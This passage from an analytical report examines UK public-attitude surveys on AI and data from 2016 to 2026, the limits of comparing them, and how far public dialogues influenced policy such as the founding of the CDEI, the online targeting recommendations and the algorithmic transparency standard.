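The following figures come from the online samples. A dash means that the CDEI's reports on later waves give no comparable figure.

| | Wave 1, late 2021 | Wave 2, mid-2022 | Wave 3, August 2023 | Wave 4, mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 4,250 | 4,320 | 4,225 | 4,947 |
| Had heard of AI | 90% | 89% | 95% | 96% |
| Could explain AI at least partly | 63% | 56% | 66% | 71% |
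| Expected a positive effect on health care | – | 57% | 51% | 52% |
| Expected a negative effect on job opportunities | – | 34% | 43% | 40% |
| Trusted the NHS to act in their best interest | 89% | 89% | 85% | 85% |
| Trusted the Government to do so | – | – | 31% | 38% |

By 2024 nearly everyone said they had heard of AI, and more people said they could explain it, but nobody checked these answers. The apparent fall in understanding between the first two waves is another reason to treat the data with caution. People are unlikely to have forgotten what AI is in six months, and the fall is too large for ordinary sampling error, so the two samples may have differed in ways that the quotas did not control.

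Expectations changed most clearly between mid-2022 and August 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. People became less hopeful about health care and more worried about jobs. The share who expected AI to make everyday tasks easier fell from 59% to 52%, and the share who expected it to make society less fair rose from 28% to 31%. By 2024 opinion on health care and jobs had roughly levelled off.

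The wave 3 and wave 4 figures for AI's overall effect on society are not directly comparable, because the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, by then renamed, changed the definition of "positive". The reported share of people expecting a positive effect rose from 14% to 43%. Respondents gave a score from 0 to 10, and earlier reports counted 8 to 10 as positive, while the wave 4 report counted 6 to 10. A person who answered 6 in both waves would therefore have moved from neutral to positive. The negative group was also widened, from scores of 0 to 3 to scores of 0 to 4, so its rise from 25% to 33% is not good evidence of a trend either. Anyone with the raw data could regroup the earlier scores to make a fair comparison.

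Respondents who had heard of AI also typed one word to describe how they felt about it. "Scary" was the most common word in all three waves for which counts are available, rising from about 9% of valid answers in 2022 to 12% in 2023 and 14% in 2024. "Good" rose from under 2% in 2023 to nearly 4% in 2024. "Robot" became much less common, and the CDEI suggested that people were starting to associate AI with chatbots instead.

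In wave 3, respondents chose up to three risks from a list as the greatest. Job losses were the most common choice, at 45%, and 34% chose humans losing control over AI. Participants in the 2023 focus groups on public services did not raise fears of human extinction themselves, but losing control is a broader worry than extinction, and people often choose a risk from a list that they would not have mentioned unprompted. The CDEI also thought that recent publicity about existential risk had influenced the survey answers.

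The tracker is less useful for measuring demand for regulation. Respondents chose up to three areas that governments should manage carefully, and health care, the military and banking came top in both 2023 and 2024. The wave 4 report suggested that a decline since 2022 in the figures for health care, police and social care might reflect growing confidence. However, the list of areas changed, and because choices were limited to three, someone could drop policing in favour of banking and still want strict rules for both.

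### What people choose when they have to compare

The tracker also included experiments in which respondents repeatedly chose between two scenarios. In wave 3, the scenarios varied in what AI would do, how it might be better than other methods, and what risk it carried. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation calculated that the AI's use accounted for more than 60% of people's choices, the risk for about 24% and the benefit for about 15% or less. People particularly liked AI that detected cancer on X-rays and disliked AI that marked homework or assessed whether someone would repay a loan. This fits the Royal Society's workshops, where participants judged each application separately. The percentages depend on the options offered, though, and the use would have seemed less important if the listed uses had been more alike.

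Half the respondents saw each risk with a safeguard, and the safeguard usually reduced the risk's influence on their choices. The risk that it would be difficult to know who was responsible for a mistake had no effect by itself, but adding an assurance that a human would always be responsible made the scenario slightly more popular. The 2016 test had found a larger effect from human involvement, but there the human approved decisions in advance rather than being responsible for them afterwards.

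Wave 4 had a similar experiment on sharing personal data. The organisations involved accounted for more than 70% of choices, safeguards for 15% and the purpose for 12%. Purpose may have mattered less than in the earlier finding, where it mattered most, because the purposes in wave 4 were vague, such as measuring the quality of an organisation's work. Respondents could also guess a purpose from an organisation's name, for example that data shared with the NHS had to do with health.

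The findings on anonymity also appear to conflict. In wave 2, people's willingness to share data depended most on whether they could be identified. The wave 4 report concluded that anonymity made little difference overall, but its experiment could not properly test this. Half the respondents saw only scenarios with anonymous data, and half saw only scenarios with identifiable data. Nobody could choose one over the other or refuse to share, so even a strong preference for anonymity could have gone unnoticed.

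### Trust, and people who are rarely online

In 2024, 85% of online respondents trusted the NHS to act in their best interest and 76% trusted academic researchers, but 38% trusted the Government and 33% trusted social media companies. Trust in the Government had risen by seven percentage points in a year. The survey began on 15 July 2024, less than two weeks after a general election brought in a new government, so the rise may have little to do with data or AI.

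The people interviewed by telephone were less trusting, with 22% trusting the Government and 42% trusting academic researchers. Their expectations for society were almost the same as the online sample's, and 43% expected AI to have a positive effect. But only 17% expected to benefit personally, compared with 39% online, and 51% expected AI to affect them badly.

These results come from very small groups. The 2024 figures on AI's expected effects come from 77 people, so the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points even if they were a simple random sample. The difference in personal expectations is too large to dismiss, but changes between waves are harder to interpret. Among those in the telephone group who knew of AI, the proportion expecting a negative effect on society rose from 3% to 38% in one year.

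The government published the wave 4 results in December 2024 and described the survey as annual. No fifth wave appears to have followed.

### DSIT's survey of 2025/26

A newer and much larger government survey, DSIT (2026), gives a better picture of current opinion. It covered 30,698 people aged 16 and over across the UK. The research company Verian ran it for DSIT between November 2025 and March 2026, writing to randomly selected addresses to invite people to respond online or on paper. Someone responded at 25% of the households, so people with little interest in the subject may still be missing.

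Almost all adults (97%) had heard of AI, and 59% had used generative AI, such as a chatbot or image generator, in the previous three months. At least 75% of every age group under 45 had used it, compared with 8% of people aged 85 or over. Three quarters of the users who answered online used it at least once a week. The most common reason people gave for not using it was that they preferred to do things without AI.

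People still worry about AI even though its use is widespread. The benefits people chose most often were easier access to information or advice (47%) and saving time (45%). But 74% worried that information from AI might be inaccurate, 69% about privacy and security, and 63% about job losses. Only 3% had no concerns, and 11% saw no benefits.

Large majorities agreed that legislation was needed to make AI safer (80%), make its development more transparent (78%), stop it replacing jobs (71%) and reduce bias (71%). Each statement was easy to agree with because it presented a desirable aim and no drawback. The results show that people broadly accept the idea of AI laws, but the statements did not test what they would give up for them, such as faster access to new medical tools.

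### Why the results do not form one trend line

Combining the surveys into a single account of ten years of public opinion can be misleading. In the 2024 tracker, 60% of online respondents had used a chatbot in the previous three months. In DSIT's survey more than a year later, 56% of adults had used AI that produces human-like text or speech. The lower figure is more likely to reflect differences between the surveys than a fall in chatbot use, since the tracker had found regular use rising between 2023 and 2024. The tracker's online sample may have contained more keen internet users, or the two descriptions may have covered different tools.

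The same problem affects opinions. In the 2024 tracker, 44% agreed that collecting and analysing data is good for society. DSIT used almost the same wording and found 64% agreement. The tracker figure had risen by only four points in almost three years, so a sudden 20-point change is unlikely. Much of the difference probably comes from how each survey found its respondents and what they read before the question.

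| | Royal Society, 2016 | Tracker, 2021 to 2024 | DSIT, 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Aged 15 and over, Great Britain | Aged 18 and over, UK | Aged 16 and over, UK |
| Method | Interviews at home | Online quota sample, with separate telephone interviews | Random addresses, online or on paper |
| Main subject | Machine learning | Data and AI | Digital life, science and AI |
| Overall effect | Benefits against risks, in five steps | Score from 0 to 10 | Score from 1 to 10 |

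Differences in wording and scales make these surveys hard to compare. The 9% who knew of machine learning in 2016 and the 97% later aware of AI do not form a trend, because many people who did not know the first term would have known the second. In both the 2023 tracker and DSIT's survey, 58% of respondents gave AI a score between 4 and 7, but this does not establish that opinion was stable, because the same score does not mean quite the same thing on the two scales. The midpoint was 5 on the tracker's scale but falls between 5 and 6 on DSIT's.

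Ipsos MORI's survey on online targeting for the CDEI cannot fill the gap between 2016 and 2021 either, because it covered one commercial practice rather than AI in general. The safest comparisons are between answers to the same question in the same series, such as the tracker's figures on health care and jobs. DSIT planned to publish comparisons over time after repeating its survey. The government abolished DSIT in the month the first results came out, so another department will have to run any second round.

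## What policymakers did with the findings

Policymakers can cite a finding from a dialogue or survey, base a recommendation on it, or change a decision because of it. A citation alone does not count as uptake, because people often cite evidence for something they already believed. Evidence that a finding shaped a recommendation should include a document that connects the two. It is harder to show that a finding changed a decision, because that depends on what ministers or officials would otherwise have done.

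### The Royal Society's recommendations

In its 2017 report on machine learning, the Royal Society described the public dialogue and then recommended that researchers keep talking to the public, with funding for this in large research programmes, and that postgraduate students of machine learning be trained in ethics. The dialogue probably contributed to both recommendations, since participants had cared so much about the people behind the technology. But a scientific academy might well have recommended public engagement anyway.

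The Society also asked research funders to support work in seven areas, including interpretability, robustness, privacy and fairness, arguing that progress there would directly address public concerns. Workshop participants had wanted to know, for example, why a machine had refused someone a mortgage. Often nobody can explain such a decision, because a neural network spreads what it has learned across a great many connections.

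The Society gave a medical example of why this matters. One model predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to develop complications or die. It rated patients who also had asthma as lower risk than doctors expected. These patients had survived more often because hospitals treated them more intensively. A hospital that trusted the model without examining it might have given them less treatment. One solution is to use simpler methods that people can follow, though these may be less accurate. Another is to train a second model to explain the first, but its explanations are approximate and can create false confidence.

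Fairness is difficult for a similar reason. Removing ethnicity from the data does not stop an algorithm from discriminating, because address, income and occupation can reveal much the same information. A stricter approach would allow only algorithms whose results can be shown not to correlate with ethnicity, and the Society wanted research into how to build them.

The Society explicitly cited public concerns, which is good evidence that the dialogue helped shape this recommendation. But researchers were already working on interpretability, so the dialogue mainly gave funders another reason to support them. The recommendation is not evidence that funders spent their money differently.

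The Royal Society wrote that the dialogue showed people already feared losing their jobs to AI. It recommended that "society" urgently consider how to share the benefits of machine learning. It didn't assign this to a particular organisation, so it is hard to check whether anyone did it.

### Regulation by sector

The Society advised against creating a governance system for machine learning as such. It argued that machine learning algorithms are computer programs, and that governing all computer programming would be odd and intrusive. Many uses, such as reducing a company's energy consumption, are uncontroversial. The difficult questions also vary by sector, so the Society wanted transport, medical and financial regulators to deal with them in their own fields. Sectors without a suitable regulator might need new arrangements.

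This advice fits the way participants judged each application separately, but it fits less well with what they wanted from regulators. Ipsos MORI summarised their views in a diagram that ends with one organisation, linked to government but not directly accountable to it, regulating the use of machine learning. Someone in Huddersfield asked whether there was "a body that's just looking at this sort of thing". But participants also seemed to assume that different uses would need different approaches, and many did not want too much regulation. Several independent sector regulators would probably have satisfied most of them, provided that together they covered every important use.

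The Society gave a retailer recommending products as one example of an uncontroversial use. Less than three years later, the CDEI recommended regulating the systems that choose content on social media, video sites and search engines. The two positions are compatible, because a shop's suggestions matter less than a social media feed. But participants in the targeting workshops became much more worried about recommendations once they understood them, which suggests that a use can seem uncontroversial partly because few people know how it works.

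The Society supported a new framework for governing data. It separated questions about data from questions about algorithms. For example, a data governance body could decide whether a lender may use certain data for mortgage decisions without needing to know which algorithm the lender used. The Society left the design of the framework to a joint study with the British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences.

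### The academies' proposal and the founding of the CDEI

The two academies published their study on 29 June 2017. According to the Royal Society's *New governance needed for data use in 21st century* (2017), they wanted a set of principles for governing data and a new independent body to oversee the whole system. The body would anticipate problems, set standards and propose solutions. It would work alongside existing organisations such as the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, rather than replace them.

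The British Academy and Royal Society's *Data governance* (2017) drew on the machine learning workshops through a review of surveys and dialogues from 2009 to 2017. The Royal Society staff who carried out the review concluded that people wanted impartial, independent oversight of new uses of data, to prevent abuse and to stop anyone from presenting a technology as accurate when it was not. Ipsos MORI had used almost the same words about the 2016 workshops. The staff also noted that participants had not agreed on what the oversight should look like.

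The workshops were only one of many sources. In surveys for the Information Commissioner's Office in 2011 and 2012–13, only about one person in three thought existing laws and practices gave enough protection. The academies could have made a case for better oversight from those surveys alone.

Before the academies published their proposal, the governing Conservative party had also promised a similar body. Its 2017 election manifesto included "an expert Data Use and Ethics Commission" to advise regulators and Parliament, as quoted in *Data Manifest(o)ations*, a post on the legal blog Panopticon. The think tank Demos welcomed the idea in its response to the manifesto. On the day the academies' report came out, the minister Matt Hancock supported an advisory body in a radio interview, according to Research Professional News. In July, Baroness Harding asked the government about its plans for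 the promised commission, according to Hansard (2017), the official record of Parliament. The academies had started their study before the manifesto appeared and may have influenced it, but the dates alone cannot establish that.

The Chancellor announced the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) in the November 2017 Budget. The Budget text, as quoted by the Cambridge research centre CSER, described an advisory body that would work with government, regulators and industry to "lay the foundations for AI adoption". A week later, the plant scientist Ottoline Leyser, who had co-chaired the academies' study, told a House of Lords committee in writing that the new centre reflected the academies' recommendations (Leyser 2017). The Nuffield Foundation, which had supported the academies' proposal, gave that proposal part of the credit in its *Response to the 2017 budget announcement on Centre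 for Data Ethics* (2017). But the Royal Statistical Society had also campaigned for a similar body, a Council for Data Ethics, and CSER's sister centre at Cambridge had long supported the idea.

The academies can therefore reasonably claim to have influenced the government's decision. The case that the public influenced it is much weaker. The academies learned that participants wanted independent oversight, and this supported their recommendation, but there is no good evidence that ministers would have decided differently without the participants' views.

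The proposal also moved further from the independent regulator that participants had tended to prefer. The academies proposed a body independent of government and industry that would mainly guide other organisations. The government then created an advisory centre. Responding to a 2018 consultation on the centre's role, the British Academy and Royal Society supported giving it no regulatory powers, partly because these might discourage organisations from working with it. They suggested that regulators might need a duty to consider its advice. The consultation drew 104 responses, and the centre began work that November as a purely advisory body, according to SCL's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation launched after Government publishes response* (2018).

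The academies also thought that public dialogue should be more prominent in the centre's objectives, and warned the government not to underestimate the resources it would need. Leyser had already argued that the public should debate the centre's form and functions. The CDEI held its workshops on online targeting the following summer.

### Recommendations on online targeting

The link between dialogue and recommendations is much clearer for online targeting. Roger Taylor, the CDEI's chair, wrote in the foreword to *Online targeting* (2020) that understanding public attitudes had been the starting point. Most of the main recommendations correspond to something participants wanted.

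| Subject | What participants wanted | What the CDEI recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Government to hold companies to account | A regulator with a code of practice and powers to demand information |
| Control | Simple settings that ideally work across services | More control for users, and support for "data intermediaries" to represent them across services |
| Political adverts | To know who is targeting them and why | Labels on electoral adverts and compulsory public archives |
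| Limits on targeting | Changes to make it safer, without losing its benefits | Standards for managing risk and protecting vulnerable people, but no specific restrictions on targeting |

Other recommendations came mainly from sources other than the dialogue. The CDEI had also used an academic overview, an open call for evidence and a review of eight regulators. It wanted public archives to cover adverts for jobs, credit and housing so that people could check for unlawful discrimination, which no workshop participant had raised unprompted. It also wanted the regulator to be able to make platforms give independent researchers secure access to their data. The platforms held much of the evidence on whether targeting contributed to problems such as radicalisation or poor mental health, so outsiders could not test this properly.

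The government had to consider the recommendations and respond publicly, but did not have to accept them. It was already planning an online harms regulator, so the basic idea did not come from the dialogue. The CDEI added that the regulator should cover targeting systems as well as harmful content, and have the power to investigate how those systems worked.

Parliament later passed the Online Safety Act 2023, which gave the communications regulator, Ofcom, powers to issue codes of practice and demand information from platforms. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to make rules on independent researchers' access to platform data. Both laws resemble parts of the CDEI's recommendations, although neither requires the public archives of political adverts that participants liked. The resemblance does not show that the dialogue changed the law, because campaigners, academics and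 members of Parliament also wanted tougher rules for platforms, and several years passed between the workshops and the legislation.

### The algorithmic transparency standard

The CDEI's research on transparency was more directly connected to a policy. In 2021, the research company BritainThinks, now Thinks Insight & Strategy, asked members of the public what government should tell people when it uses algorithms to help make decisions. Participants wanted brief, simple information for everyone and more detail for experts and anyone else interested.

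Later that year, the government published the first version of what is now the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template that public bodies use to describe their algorithmic tools. The first version had one tier of short, non-technical information and a second, more detailed tier. The government later made the standard compulsory for its departments.

Among the AI and data projects, this is the one in which the public's views most likely changed a decision. Participants had a specific preference, officials were designing the standard at the time, and the result closely matched what participants wanted. But officials might have separated simple from technical information anyway, as many public documents do. The decision was also fairly small, because the standard lets people find out about an algorithm but gives them no say in whether a public body uses it.

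In a letter answering a question about public trust in AI, DSIT listed the standard among the policies that guide public bodies' use of AI. It linked these policies to principles in the government's 2023 white paper on AI regulation. The standard came out two years before the white paper, so it cannot have come from those principles, though they may describe it well.

### Policing and the tracker survey

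The influence of the policing dialogue is harder to trace. Participants wanted human oversight of AI and expected police to manage bias and errors, but lawyers, police officers and software suppliers could all recommend the same safeguards for their own reasons. If the Home Office adopts such safeguards, that alone will not show that it listened to the dialogue. Evidence would have to come from documents explaining the decision, or from a detail that only participants had proposed.

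The tracker survey has a similar problem, because many people can use it without basing any particular decision on it. In October 2023, a parliamentary question asked how the government planned to encourage public participation in questions about AI, and what role citizens' assemblies might have. In his reply, *Artificial Intelligence*, the DSIT minister Viscount Camrose (2023) mentioned the tracker, focus groups and deliberative dialogues. He said that people across government, academia and the private sector used the CDEI's findings, but he gave no example of a decision the findings had affected and did not mention citizens' assemblies.

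Much of Camrose's answer was about other kinds of participation. An open survey for the 2021 National AI Strategy had received more than 400 responses, and more than 400 individuals and organisations had contributed to the AI white paper. Before its 2023 AI summit, the government had also held events with academic and industry bodies and answered questions on social media. These exercises can give officials useful expertise, but they do not replace a public dialogue, because people choose whether to respond and many who do have a professional interest.

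### The dispute over legitimacy and power

One criticism of public dialogues is that they make decisions look legitimate without giving the public any power over them. The American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein made a well-known version of this argument in 1969. She classed consultation as a form of tokenism because it gives people no assurance that anyone will act on their concerns. A public body that commissions a dialogue usually chooses the subject and the timing, and can ignore the results.

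The founding of the CDEI gives the criticism some support, since participants who wanted a regulator got an advisory body instead. However, the Royal Society had commissioned those workshops and could not promise participants a regulator. The criticism would be stronger where a department held a dialogue, said it had listened and then did what it had already planned.

Sciencewise's principles leave decisions to ministers, so it does not claim to transfer power to the public. Its director, Weeks, defends this approach by citing the 2012 dialogue on mitochondrial donation, the three-person form of IVF. The fertility regulator also consulted almost 2,000 other stakeholders on the technique. Weeks argues that the dialogue brought out people's ethical concerns and let policymakers write rules that addressed them, which made the technique more acceptable. There was little public debate when news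 outlets reported in summer 2025 that eight babies had been born free of mitochondrial disease.

The example cannot show how much of the calm was due to the dialogue. Public opinion might have softened anyway as the science developed and Parliament debated the change. A critic could also object to using greater acceptance as the measure of success, because acceptance would probably rise whether a dialogue had improved the rules or only made people feel better about them. A specific rule that the regulator changed after hearing from participants would be better evidence.

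Mitochondrial donation was also an easier subject for a dialogue than most uses of AI. It was a single medical technique that already had a specialist regulator, and Parliament had a clear choice about whether to allow it. Machine learning has thousands of uses and many regulators, and companies can release new products without asking anyone. The transparency standard was more like mitochondrial donation, because officials had one document to write and could use the public's answers while writing it.

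Some of the obstacles arise before a dialogue starts. *Demand and delivery of public engagement on data and AI* (2026), by Judith Townend for Connected by Data, examines why government departments do or do not involve the public, focusing on justice and education. It draws on interviews with eight civil servants and participation specialists in spring and summer 2026. Interviewees first answered questions about a hypothetical situation so that they could speak more freely than they might about their own department.

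Most of them described a risk-averse culture in which civil servants feared the consequences of opening their work to the public and the media. They also thought that budgets and time depended on whether senior officials valued public engagement. But they saw the government's enthusiasm for AI as an opportunity, because well-planned engagement on AI could make the practice more widely accepted in the civil service.

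Eight interviews cannot show how common these attitudes are. All the interviewees had worked on participation projects, so they may have been more sympathetic to public engagement than most officials, and Connected by Data campaigns for more of it. But if officials avoid consulting the public on subjects that could embarrass them, as the interviewees' account suggests, dialogues will tend to be about safer subjects, and a study of completed dialogues would miss this.

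Connected by Data recommends that departments make better use of existing participation programmes and pay for independent evaluations to find out which methods work. To measure a dialogue's influence, evaluators would need to keep tracking policy for years after the results come out. Parliament approved mitochondrial donation three years after the dialogue on it, and the Online Safety Act came four years after the targeting workshops.
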